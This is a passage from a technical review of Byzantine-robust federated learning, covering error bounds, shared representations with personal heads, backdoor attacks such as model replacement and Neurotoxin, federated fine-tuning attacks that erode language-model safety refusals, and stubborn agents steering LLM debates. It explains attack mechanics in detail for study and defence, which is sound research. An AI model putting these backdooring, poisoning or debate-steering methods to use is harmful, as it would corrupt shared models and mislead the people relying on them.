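In recent work, Shi and colleagues divide the error into an optimisation error, which training can remove, and a Byzantine error, which it cannot. Some earlier methods had proven error floors that stayed high even when very few clients were corrupted. Shi and colleagues show that the floor on the length of the honest gradient must be at least of order √κ·G, and they design methods that reach this bound for non-convex losses. These methods also need the fewest possible gradient evaluations, apart from logarithmic factors. For strongly convex losses, the floor they prove for their method is still √(L/μ) times higher than the lower bound, where L is the largest curvature.

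Ruan and colleagues extend their analysis of training on random batches to (G, B)-dissimilarity. With or without momentum, the error floor is its value at B = 0 divided by 1 − κB². Differences in curvature therefore multiply the existing error. The floor doubles when κB² is 0.5 and is ten times as high when κB² is 0.9. Matching lower bounds again show that no better guarantee is possible from κ alone.

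Both analyses treat G and B as given. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how much the honest gradients differ at each step of training. In its linear model, each honest client has its own true parameters and draws τ new examples every round. The quantity that plays the role of B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. With enough examples per round, training converges for any fixed κ, so the condition κB² < 1 no longer restricts the rule. An error floor proportional to κ remains, and it grows with the squared distances between the honest clients' true parameters.

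This is consistent with the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²), because Toso and colleagues assume that the inputs have the same spread in every direction for every honest client. All the honest losses then have the same curvature, apart from sampling error, which rules out indifferent clients like the three people in the meeting example. They also assume that each client draws new examples in every round, which excludes a hospital that trains repeatedly on the same records.

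Privacy adds a further cost. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, consider a trusted server that must hide each client's entire dataset. Replacing one honest client's data may change the probability of any published result only slightly, by a factor of at most e^ε apart from a small failure probability p. For a model with d parameters, they prove that the squared length of the honest gradient is at least of order

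(f/n)G² + (1 + f/n) · dG² log(1/p)/(ε²(n − f)²).

The first term comes from corruption and the second mainly from privacy. The factor 1 + f/n comes from their interaction and increases the second term by less than half, because f is below n/2. If the number of clients doubles and the corrupted fraction stays the same, the second term falls to a quarter while the first does not change, so corruption matters more than privacy in a large enough network. Xiang and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this bound for strongly convex losses, up to constant factors.

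### When the floor disappears

Momentum can remove the part of the floor that comes from noise. The rest is proportional to G², so it vanishes if the honest clients' gradients are all zero at the same model. This condition is much weaker than requiring identical data. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that it typically holds for overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every client's data at once. As training approaches a model where the honest gradients are all zero, the honest updates all shrink, so a corrupted update stands out more.

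Their theorem requires three things:

- G is zero.
- The aggregation rule becomes exact as the honest updates converge, without being told how much they differ.
- B² is below 1/(60cδ), where δ is the corrupted fraction and c is a constant of the rule.

With c = 1 and 10% of clients corrupted, B² must be below 1/6. Karimireddy and colleagues reply that this is not a strict constraint, because one can always describe the same clients with a smaller B and a larger G. But G is then nonzero, so the floor returns. In their experiments, B² fell as they enlarged the network, and larger networks reached a lower training loss despite the corrupted clients.

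A shared optimum is also not enough if too many clients are indifferent. In the meeting example, G is zero in both cases, yet no rule can find the right place, because people who don't mind where they meet have no single best place to name. Xiang and colleagues note that corrupted clients are easy to exclude when G is zero and each honest client has only one best model, since more than half of the clients then name the same model.

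Making the model larger cannot help when clients want different outputs for the same input. If two people type the same words and want different suggestions, no single model that sees only those words can satisfy both.

### The cost to honest minorities

In the ten-client example, every (f, κ)-robust rule with f = 2 must output 0. If the two clients at 1 are corrupted, the eight honest clients agree exactly, and the definition allows no error when the honest variance is zero. The server receives the same values when all ten clients are honest, so the rule still outputs 0, although the true mean is then 0.2. In general, a rule that is robust to f corrupted clients must ignore any f clients when all the others agree, even if those f are honest.

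The earlier test with unbalanced digits showed this kind of effect without any corrupted clients. Karimireddy and colleagues ran a similar test in which the clients also held different digits, and the most common digit had 500 times as many images as the rarest. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. They attribute the lower accuracy to models that had learned only the two or three most common digits.

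These percentages understate the harm because the test images had the same imbalance. The three most common digits made up about 87% of them, so a model that never recognised the other seven could still score about 87%. A client with only rare digits would get almost no benefit from such a model, even though it had followed the rule and contributed its updates.

Better rules can avoid much of this loss. After pairing, the geometric median reached 97.3% and the coordinate-wise median 95.6%, while centered clipping reached 98.8% even without pairing. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore recommend clipping for practical use. But the test included no attackers, so it shows only that a robust rule need not discard minority data when every client is honest. When some clients are corrupted, the server still has to decide how much unusual data to trust.

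Choosing the clipping radius τ amounts to guessing whether the minority is honest. In the ten-client example, with clipping started from the honest mean, the ideal τ derived by Wang and colleagues is 0 if the two clients at 1 are corrupted, so their updates have no effect. If those two are honest, the ideal τ is 0.87, and their updates count in full because they are 0.75 from the honest mean.

The server needs evidence beyond the clients' messages to do better than guess which unusual updates come from an honest minority and which from attackers. Ruan and colleagues mention methods that give each client a trust score, typically by using clean data that the server holds, but they add that servers often have no such data. If a server does have some, it must include examples like the minority's, or the minority's updates will still look suspicious. Another solution is to let the model differ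 between clients, for instance by giving each client its own output layer.

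## A shared representation with personal output layers

Clients that want different outputs for the same input can train most of a network together. The layers below the output turn an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called features. All clients learn this feature map, or representation, jointly. Each client then fits its own output layer, or head, to its own data and keeps the head private. For example, two people who want different suggestions after the same words can use the same features, which their heads combine differently.

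Earlier methods also split a network this way, but FedRep, the algorithm introduced in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021), came with a guarantee for linear models. In each round, a client takes many steps to improve its head and then a few to improve the feature map. It sends only the map to the server, which averages the maps it receives. If inputs have d measurements and the number of features is small and fixed, the number of examples each of n clients needs grows as d/n + log n, compared with d for a client that learns alone.

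FedRep assumes that every client is honest. *Partially Personalized Federated Learning* (Mishchenko, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar method that replaces the average with a robust aggregation rule. It proves that this method finds the right shared parameters exactly despite a small fraction of Byzantine clients, if a single setting of the shared parameters lets every honest client fit its data perfectly. Making every parameter personal always meets this condition, but then the clients no longer cooperate.

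### Why honest updates come to agree

Suppose every example has two uncorrelated measurements, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Only x₁ matters, and client i's label is w_i x₁. The shared map combines the measurements into one feature,

z = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ,

and client i predicts h_i z. The map is correct at θ = 0. For any θ, the client's best head is h_i = w_i cos θ. With this head, the slope of its loss (half the mean squared error) with respect to θ is

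w_i² sin θ cos θ.

Let three honest clients have w = 1, −1 and 2. In a single model, the best common weight on x₁ is 2/3, where their gradients are −1/3, 5/3 and −4/3, and further training does not remove this disagreement. With personal heads, the slopes of their losses with respect to θ are 0.43, 0.43 and 1.73 when θ is 30 degrees, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.21 when it is 3 degrees. The clients with w = 1 and w = −1 need opposite predictions but send the same update, because a better feature helps both equally. As the map approaches the correct one, all honest updates shrink to zero, and so does the error that a robust rule allows.

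In the previous section's terms, personal heads have made G zero but left B² at 0.5, because the client with w = 2 depends more on the feature and pulls four times as hard. A client with w = 0 would be like the people who don't mind where they meet, since its updates would carry no information about the map.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, analyse nonlinear feature maps and limited data. They assume that each honest client's labels are a linear function of the true features, with the client's own coefficients, plus noise. A round has four steps:

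1. The server sends the current feature map to the clients.
2. Each client draws τ new examples and finds the head that fits them best.
3. It draws τ more examples, computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the map, and averages this with its earlier gradients using momentum.
4. The server combines these averages with an (f, κ)-robust rule and moves the map a small step.

The heads never leave the clients, so a corrupted client can harm others only through the map.

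The main theorem concerns the honest clients' average gradient with respect to the map. With high probability, its squared length, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

Δ₀/√T + κ(C p/(τN) + σ² max(p, m)/τ) + (κ + κ² + (1 + κ)/N) σ_g²/√T,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here N = n − f is the number of honest clients, p is the number of shared parameters, m is the number of parameters in one head, and C depends on the size of the predictions and the label noise.

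- **Starting error.** Δ₀ measures how far training starts from the solution. Its contribution halves when the number of rounds quadruples.
- **Limited data.** The terms in the first bracket shrink as clients use more examples per round, but more rounds don't reduce them. More honest clients reduce only the part with N, because they pool their data to learn the map. The other part comes from label noise with variance σ², which makes honest updates differ from one another.
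- **Gradient noise.** Clients estimate gradients from random samples, with variance σ_g². This term shrinks with more rounds because the theorem uses steps of size 1/√T.

No term in the bound contains the differences between the honest clients' heads, which cause the error floor in a single model. In a related bound on prediction errors, the limited-data terms are multiplied by 1 + κ + κ² instead of κ, so they remain even without corruption (κ = 0). At κ = 0.5, they are 1.75 times as large as at κ = 0.

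The bound is weak for large networks because max(p, m)/τ is small only if each client has more examples per round than the map has parameters. Toso and colleagues trained a map with at least 300,000 parameters on colour images, and each client had 500 training examples, so this ratio was at least 600. Their experiments can show that the method works at that size, but the theorem does not explain why.

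### Conditions behind the guarantee

The analysis assumes that training starts close to the true map and stays there, but it does not prove that robust aggregation keeps it there during an attack. For linear models, Collins and colleagues obtain a good starting point from statistics that the clients send, but they did not design this step to withstand Byzantine clients.

The networks in the classification experiments violate another condition, which rules out nearby parameter settings that fit equally well. Their hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so doubling all the weights into a unit and halving those out of it changes no predictions. Collins and colleagues avoid a similar problem in the linear case by measuring the distance between the spaces that the features span, instead of between parameters.

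The true map must also work for every honest client. If one client's labels depended on x₂ in the example above, θ = 0 would be wrong for it and no head could compensate. The honest clients' gradients would still differ where they average to zero, so the error floor would return. The proof also requires each client to fit its head exactly in every round, and Toso and colleagues leave the effect of imperfectly fitted heads to future work.

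Finally, κ must be below a threshold that depends on the problem, so in practice the corrupted fraction must be small. In earlier work on regression with a single model, Toso and colleagues replaced such a limit with a requirement for more examples per client, and they leave open whether the same is possible here. More data cannot always be enough, as a version of the meeting example shows. Suppose that of nine clients, three have labels that depend only on x₁, three have labels that depend only on x₂, and three have labels that are always 0. If one of the two groups with nonzero labels is corrupted, a map with one feature can fit all the honest clients perfectly, but the server again has no way to determine which group is corrupted. A guarantee that allows a third or more of the clients to be corrupted would have to exclude groups like these.

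### Experiments against a single model

Toso and colleagues compared their method with robust training of a single model on three tasks:

- CIFAR-10 contains colour images in ten classes. They divided it among 100 clients so that each had only two classes.
- FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and each writer was one client.
- The third task was to predict exam scores at 139 London schools, with each school as a client.

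Each round had 50 honest and 5 Byzantine clients in the classification tasks, and 20 honest and 5 Byzantine clients in the exam task. The Byzantine clients either sent the honest mean plus 1.5 standard deviations, as in *A Little Is Enough*, or copied one honest client. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing, then Krum or the trimmed mean. The table shows averages over three runs, as percent accuracy for classification and mean squared error for exam scores.

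| Task and attack | Krum, single model | Krum, shared map | Trimmed mean, single model | Trimmed mean, shared map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mimic | 46.4 | 88.5 | 47.2 | 88.5 |
| FEMNIST, *A Little Is Enough* | 73.0 | 91.9 | 73.1 | 92.0 |
| FEMNIST, mimic | 70.3 | 92.4 | 70.7 | 92.5 |
| Exam scores, *A Little Is Enough* | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.632 |
| Exam scores, mimic | 0.653 | 0.630 | 0.653 | 0.630 |

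The gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 38.3 and 42.1 points across both attacks and both rules. These results come from the usual cross-entropy loss. The theory covers a squared loss, which gave similar results.

The exam results are less striking. Predicting each school's average score already gives an error of 0.883. Under the mimic attack, the shared map improved on the single model by only 3.5%, about as much as the results varied between runs. The attack was also weaker than the original version, because the corrupted clients copied the first honest client sampled instead of one chosen for being unusual.

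### How much of the gain is robustness

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 does not come from resisting attacks. Collins and colleagues divided the images in the same way, with two classes per client, but had no corrupted clients. Their single model reached 42.7% accuracy and FedRep reached 87.7%, a gap slightly larger than the one under attack. A single model has to choose among ten classes, while a personal head learns which two its client has. Guessing between those two classes would give 50% accuracy, more than the single model achieved in either study.

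Two other results from Collins and colleagues weaken the case for learning the map jointly on this task. Training a single model and then letting each client adjust only its output layer also gave 87.7%, and clients that trained entirely alone reached 89.8%. Toso and colleagues tested neither alternative, so their 88.5% under attack does not show that the clients gained anything from cooperating.

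The FEMNIST results are better evidence of robustness. Mishchenko and colleagues found that, without attackers, a personal output layer raised accuracy only from 93.2% to 93.6%, so personalisation alone may not explain a gain of about 20 points under attack. This comparison is rough because the two studies trained their models differently. Toso and colleagues also varied the number of honest clients per round while keeping five corrupted ones. With only ten honest clients, the shared map's accuracy stayed near 90% under the mimic attack, while the single model's fell sharply.

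A more direct test measures how much accuracy each method loses under attack. *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Le and Moothedath, 2025) reports results with and without corrupted clients, which added random noise to their updates. For each case, the table shows the result from whichever defence did better, Krum or the geometric median. The last column gives the accuracy Collins and colleagues measured for clients training alone, with the same numbers of clients and classes.

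| Data, clients (corrupted), classes per client | Single model: no attack → attack | Shared map: no attack → attack | Training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 (20), 2 | 40.1 → 36.4 | 87.7 → 80.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 (20), 5 | 62.6 → 42.3 | 80.2 → 61.8 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 (100), 2 | 36.7 → 31.8 | 80.8 → 75.9 | 78.3 |
| FEMNIST, 150 (50), 3 | 50.4 → 38.4 | 76.6 → 55.3 | 60.9 |

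The shared map is more accurate throughout, but in three of the four settings it loses at least as many points of accuracy as the single model. This may be partly because the single model has less accuracy to lose. Robust aggregation still matters, since in the first setting the shared-map method reached 80.3% with Krum but 52% with plain averaging, which is close to guessing between two classes. Robust aggregation also helped new clients that received the finished map and trained only a head.

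The last column is more worrying. The shared map beat training alone in three of the four settings without attackers, but did worse than training alone in all four under attack. The networks differed between the two studies, and Le and Moothedath did not use nearest-neighbour mixing, which might have reduced the losses. But the comparison suggests that corrupted clients can cancel the benefit of cooperation even when a defence prevents collapse.

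### Choosing how much to cooperate

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, study this trade-off for clients that mix a local model with a robust group model. In their simplest case, each client wants to estimate the mean of its own data. It gives weight λ to the group's robust estimate and 1 − λ to its own average. If v is the variance of its own average, D the squared distance between its true mean and the honest clients' mean, and Δ² the variance of the honest clients' true means, the best weight according to their error bound is approximately

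λ = v/((1 + κ)v + D + κΔ²)

when there are many honest clients. For example, suppose each client has 20 measurements with a standard deviation of 15, so that v is 11.25, and D and Δ² are both 4. The best λ is 0.74 if κ is 0 and 0.49 if κ is 0.5. Even if all honest clients have the same mean, λ should not exceed 1/(1 + κ), because corrupted members make the group's estimate less reliable. In a simulation with 150 corrupted clients out of 600, the best λ halved the error compared with using local data alone.

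This formula does not apply directly to a shared feature map, since a map can suit clients whose complete models differ greatly. But the same choice arises when the map is imperfect or under attack. A client can train one model on the shared features and another entirely on its own data, then keep whichever does better on held-out examples. This limits how much accuracy the client can lose to a damaged map. It offers little protection against a backdoor in the map, because ordinary examples don't trigger the backdoor.

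## Hidden behaviour planted in a jointly trained model

A group of clients can converge to a model that passes every ordinary test and still contains a backdoor. Honest clients correct the model's mistakes only on inputs they have, so the behaviour an attacker planted on other inputs may remain.

Suppose a model predicts wx + bt, where x is an ordinary measurement and t is 1 if the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase, and 0 otherwise. The right answer is always x, so w should be 1 and b should be 0. If no honest client has an example with the trigger, t is 0 throughout their data, and the gradient for b is zero whatever b is. The model with w = 1 and b = 10 is then a collective fixed point, as is the model with w = 1 and b = 0, and the two make identical predictions on all honest data. If an attacker sets b to 10 once and leaves, honest training never undoes the change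 because the update rule, like pure averaging, does not correct shifts in this direction.

### Model replacement

Under plain averaging, one client can install such a model in a single round. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement. The server updates the global model G using the models L_i that the selected clients return:

G_new = G + (η/n) Σ_i (L_i − G),

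where n is the total number of clients and η is the server's learning rate. The attacker trains a model X on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, so that it does well on both. It then multiplies the difference X − G by n/η before sending it. The server's factor η/n cancels this, so the new model is X plus whatever the honest clients contribute. Near convergence, the honest updates almost cancel one another, and the new model is almost exactly X.

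For example, let n = 80,000 and η = 800, roughly the values in the word-prediction experiment, so n/η is 100. One parameter is at 2.0 and the attacker wants it at 2.3. An ordinary update of 0.3 would move it by only 0.003, so the attacker sends 30, which moves it by 0.3. If the other 99 selected clients' updates add up to 0.2, they contribute 0.002, and the parameter ends at 2.302. An attacker who doesn't know n/η can raise the scaling factor from round to round until the backdoor works.

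Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and made a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". After one attacker took part in one round of training, backdoor accuracy rose to almost 100%, while accuracy on the main task did not change. A single update could also plant ten sentence backdoors, each with at least 90% accuracy. The image results are weak evidence about how the model treats other striped cars, because backdoor accuracy was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out photographs.

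When attackers could take part repeatedly, 8 of the 80,000 clients were enough to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50% in word prediction. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed far more clients. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results give 2.5%, which would be about 2,000.

### Why rare inputs are easier to capture

In the trigger example, suppose that a share q of the honest examples now contain the trigger and are labelled correctly. If the trigger is unrelated to x and x averages zero, each honest step of size γ multiplies b by 1 − γq. An attacker who keeps pushing b by e per round can then hold it at e/(γq), the most that the displacement bound allows. With γ = 0.1 and e = 0.001, that value is 0.1 if a tenth of the honest examples contain the trigger, and 10 if one in a thousand does.

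*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes edge-case backdoors, which target inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that hardly ever occur in the training or test data. In one case, an attacker taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The standard dataset contains many planes, but none from that airline. The attacks worked on image and text tasks with 0.5% to 1% of clients corrupted. They became weaker when honest clients also had correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, but remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of those inputs.

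Wang and colleagues also link backdoors to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. If changes of size at most ε can make a network misclassify k chosen inputs, an attacker can instead change the weights of one layer so that the network misclassifies the original inputs. The weight change need not be larger than

ε√k/ρ,

and it leaves the network's output on every training example as it was. The number ρ is small if the layer responds to some examples in nearly the same way, so a backdoor is cheaper when its inputs are unlike the ordinary ones. The theorem requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are training and backdoor examples together, which is unusual for large datasets. It explains why large networks have room for backdoors more than it measures the room in any particular network.

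Finding a backdoor can be hard even for someone who has the whole model and knows the correct answers. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network differs anywhere from a reference function is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. This is a worst-case result, so a particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

### How long a backdoor lasts

In real networks, the same parameters process triggered and ordinary inputs, so honest updates usually disturb a backdoor even if no honest client's data contains the trigger. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes the backdoor as a set of weights that the attacker has changed. Any honest update that changes one of these weights may erase the backdoor, so the chance that it survives falls with every round after the attacker leaves.

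Their attack relies on a small number of parameters accounting for most of the length of an honest update. The attacker finds the parameters that moved most in the last change to the global model, for example the top 1%, and trains the backdoor without changing them. Honest training quickly restores the parameters it updates often, but it has little effect on the rest, where the backdoor is stored.

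Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack in which its accuracy stays above 50%. For a backdoor that starts near 100%, this is roughly a half-life. The table gives lifespans for a word predictor trained on Reddit posts. The server limited the length of updates in every case.

| Test | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 11 | 67 |
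| Three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round instead of 10 | 56 | 154 |
| Separate test, without added noise | 17 | 70 |
| The same test, with added noise | 13 | 41 |

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how sharply the backdoor's loss curves around the attacked model. The loss curved less sharply with Neurotoxin, so a given disturbance from honest training damages the backdoor less.

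The timing of an attack also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early, when honest updates are large and point in similar directions, soon disappeared, while those planted near convergence lasted much longer. In their image task, backdoor accuracy fell after the attack and then rose again while only honest clients were training. They suggest that the attack had moved the model towards a region of backdoored solutions, and that honest training then converged to one of them.

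Newer papers report much longer backdoor lifespans. *SPA* (2025) kept backdoor accuracy above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack, with no defence in place. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), attackers took part for 400 rounds and the backdoor then remained stable for over 1,000. But *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports backdoor accuracy above 50% in at most 10 rounds after the attack, and above 25% in 272 to 387 rounds. The measured lifespan therefore depends heavily on the accuracy threshold, and a backdoor that works a quarter of the time may still be useful to an attacker.

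Comparisons between these figures are unreliable. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *BackFed* that published attacks differ in how often attackers take part and in whether they share one poisoned dataset, which strongly affects how long some backdoors last. They also report that Neurotoxin's experiments used the same poisoned examples for training and testing. Its backdoor lifespans may therefore partly reflect memorised examples, although this presumably affects the ordinary attack as well. Another attack, A3FL, became much weaker after Dao and colleagues corrected a programming error that had allowed impossible pixel values.

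### Fine-tuning language models together

Organisations can also use federated learning to adapt a language model to private data. They usually freeze the original model and train small added matrices, a method called LoRA. Corrupted clients can use this process to plant backdoors or to weaken the safety training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, studied the second kind of attack, using corrupted clients that train on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, tested backdoors, including one that makes a model answer negatively when a trigger appears. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, examined clients that follow the procedure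 but have unknowingly collected poisoned data. The table shows results for models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Study and measure | Corrupted clients | Plain averaging | With a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, safe answers to harmful requests (66% without an attack) | 3 of 10 | 11% or 26%, depending on the attack data | 10% to 28% with six robust rules |
| Chen and colleagues, success of the trigger for negative answers | up to 4 of 10 | 44% to 92% | 49% to 88% with FLAME, 53% to 94% with FreqFed |
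| Zhao and colleagues, success of the trigger | 4 of 10 | over 60% | close to 0% with Krum and FreqFed |

FLAME groups updates by direction, discards outliers, then clips the rest and adds noise. FreqFed compares the frequency components of updates.

The attack by Ye and colleagues barely affected the model's helpfulness score, which fell from 4.19 to 4.14 or stayed the same. The attack has no trigger, so a safety test would expose it, but a test of ordinary usefulness would not. They argue that robust rules fail because honest and corrupted clients are learning much the same thing, namely to answer instructions directly and in detail. When clients' updates were compared for similarity, the corrupted ones did not form a separate cluster.

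Their set-up also makes robust aggregation look worse than it is. The server selected only 3 of the 10 clients in each round, so in about 18% of rounds two or three of them were corrupted. No robust rule can work in such a round. Krum's original guarantee doesn't cover even one corrupted client out of three. According to the abstract, existing defences improved safety by at most 4%, but the detailed results include larger gains. On one measure, a rule called DnC raised the safe share from 31% to 46%.

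In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor out as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, although the paper calls existing defences fundamentally ineffective. Both failed above half, as any rule that trusts the majority must. The main danger is that poisoned data from a public source can reach every client. When Zhao and colleagues spread it evenly over all clients, poisoning 2% of the training data gave the backdoor a success rate above 70%, and 6% gave about 95%. The server then has no majority of clean clients to follow. *ProtegoFed* (2026) therefore applies the defence to the clients' data instead of their updates.

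FreqFed failed against 4 corrupted clients out of 10 in one study and succeeded in the other, possibly because the studies divided data among clients differently. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, all clients drew on the same mixture of data, while in Chen and colleagues' the mixture varied between clients. When the mixture varied, FLAME caught only 8% to 31% of the corrupted updates, depending on the attack, and rejected 40% to 61% of the honest ones.

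Chen and colleagues propose looking for unusually similar updates, since corrupted clients share a goal and honest ones have varied data. Their server links clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction and discards those with an unusual position in the resulting network of clients. The method caught 95.5% of corrupted updates, wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones and reduced the success of the negative-answer trigger on Llama 2 to zero. But the five attacks they tested were not designed to evade this check, and attackers who know of it could make their updates less similar.

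The reported perplexity scores also give reason to doubt that the models in this study were working properly. Perplexity measures how many equally likely next words a model is in effect choosing between. Chen and colleagues report 353 for their method and over 100,000 for the others. The score for plain averaging, about 256,000, is worse than the model would get by guessing uniformly from its entire vocabulary.

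LoRA can create a further weakness because the change to the model is the product of two matrices, A and B, and some systems let clients send them separately without checking the product. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, construct matrices that each look harmless but have a harmful product. As a simple illustration, suppose A is the row (1, 0) and B is the column (0, 1), so their product is 0. If a client sends the column (1, 0) as B instead, its length is the same but the product is 1. Standard anomaly detectors did not detect the attack on several language models.

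### Backdoors in a shared encoder

Personal output layers do not protect clients from a backdoor in their shared layers, often called an encoder. Clients can also train an encoder together without labels. One common method, contrastive learning, trains the encoder to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image.

*ADCA* (2026) describes an attack on such an encoder. Corrupted clients train it to satisfy two conditions:

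- An image with the trigger gets almost the same features as an image from a class the attacker has chosen.
- Images from that class keep the features they have in the current global model.

Suppose the encoder maps stop signs to the features (1, 0) and speed limit signs to (0, 1). The attacker makes it map any speed limit sign with a yellow sticker to (1, 0) as well. A client that later trains its own output layer on clean pictures correctly learns that (1, 0) means "stop". Its model then reads the stickered sign as a stop sign, even though the client's data and output layer are both sound. Many later models may use the same encoder and inherit the fault. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) reviews an attack called BAGEL that carries over between tasks in this way, which makes the backdoor difficult to contain once it is in the encoder.

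### Defences and what they cost

Limiting the length of updates is the natural defence against model replacement. If the limit is the length of a typical honest update, an update 100 times as long loses 99% of its effect. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a limit reduced backdoor accuracy on an image task from 90% to 26% without affecting ordinary accuracy, but backdoor accuracy on Reddit posts remained between 60% and 70%.

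Attackers can adapt to norm limits by sending smaller updates more often. While training, Wang and colleagues' attacker repeatedly pulls its model back within the permitted distance of the global model. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) changes only the parameters that represent a few rare words. Norm limits that left ordinary performance intact barely affected its final success.

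Adding random noise to the model after clipping blurs small changes such as a backdoor. On the image task above, a little noise and a tighter clipping limit reduced backdoor accuracy to 16%. The rare-word attack still reached about 75% backdoor accuracy when the noise was strong enough to interfere with the main task. Chen and colleagues stopped every backdoor with stronger noise, but their language model then produced nonsense. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, noise also reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on ordinary images, so it did the most harm to clients with unusual data.

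Outlier filters have a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest planes to ten honest clients, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. Krum can even help an attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that Krum is likely to select a backdoored model that is close to the current global model, and the server then adopts the selected model whole instead of averaging it with others. Such filters also need access to individual updates. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the updates, because an individual update can reveal private data.

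The server can instead try to repair the finished model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 1,000 examples, generated by another language model, that paired ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. This raised the share of safe answers to 83% or 84%, compared with 66% when there was no attack, and left helpfulness about the same. When the attacked model generated the examples itself, the share was 73%. The repair works because the server knows which behaviour it wants to restore, but with a backdoor it usually doesn't know the trigger.

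Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that filtering and repair fail in opposite cases. Filters catch corrupted updates that lie far from the honest ones, while fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors that changed the model only a little. An attacker can therefore try to stay close enough to the honest updates to pass the filter while changing the model too much for fine-tuning to repair. The researchers designed such attacks and broke 13 defences using at most 4 corrupted clients out of 20, and sometimes only one.

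They therefore combine a filter such as Krum or FLAME with fine-tuning at a high learning rate, and limit the size of each step because fine-tuning without this limit often destroyed the model. Three of these combinations withstood every attack they tried, including one in which the attacker sees all honest updates before sending its own. It remains a conjecture that the two methods can overlap and close the gap completely.

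The combination also requires the server to have clean data. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 images, fewer than an average client holds, and suggest that one trusted client or volunteers could supply them. Dao and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic because federated learning exists to keep such data away from the server.

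## Language model agents that debate towards an answer

Corrupted agents can also mislead a group in which no model's parameters change. When language models debate, each agent answers a question, reads some of the other agents' answers and reasons, and revises its own answer, usually over several rounds. The group has reached a collective fixed point when further discussion changes no agent's answer. Developers use debate to catch mistakes that a single model would make.

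An attacker may need only persistence to steer a group's decision. In *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), from the science news service idw, Samira Abedini of the German research centre CISPA describes an open network of agents from several providers, in which one provider sets up its agent to do this. The agent keeps arguing for one position through the normal channels, without taking over the other agents or altering their instructions.

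### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Under plain averaging, a stubborn member of this kind eventually takes over every agent it can reach. In 1990, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a model in which people also stay attached to their first opinion. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply it to language models. Let b_i(t) be agent i's belief after t rounds, such as the probability it gives to a certain answer, and let s_i be its starting belief. Then

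b_i(t + 1) = γs_i + (1 − γ)[αb_i(t) + (1 − α) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)].

The stubbornness γ is the weight on an agent's starting belief. The rest of the weight is split between the agent's current belief and its neighbours' beliefs, and α is the part that goes to the current belief. The attention weights w_ij add up to 1. With γ = 0, this is the DeGroot model.

For example, if γ is 1/3 and α is 1/2, an agent's new belief is the plain average of its starting belief, its current belief and its neighbours' average belief. Suppose the agent starts by giving a false answer a probability of 0%, and its only neighbour always gives that answer 100%. The agent's belief in the false answer rises to 33%, then 44%, then 48%, and settles at 50%. If its starting belief had no weight, its belief in the false answer would rise to 50%, then 75%, then 87.5%, and approach 100%.

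Once beliefs have settled, the current belief drops out of the equation, which leaves

b_i = (1 − ψ)s_i + ψ Σ_j w_ij b_j, where ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α)/(1 − (1 − γ)α).

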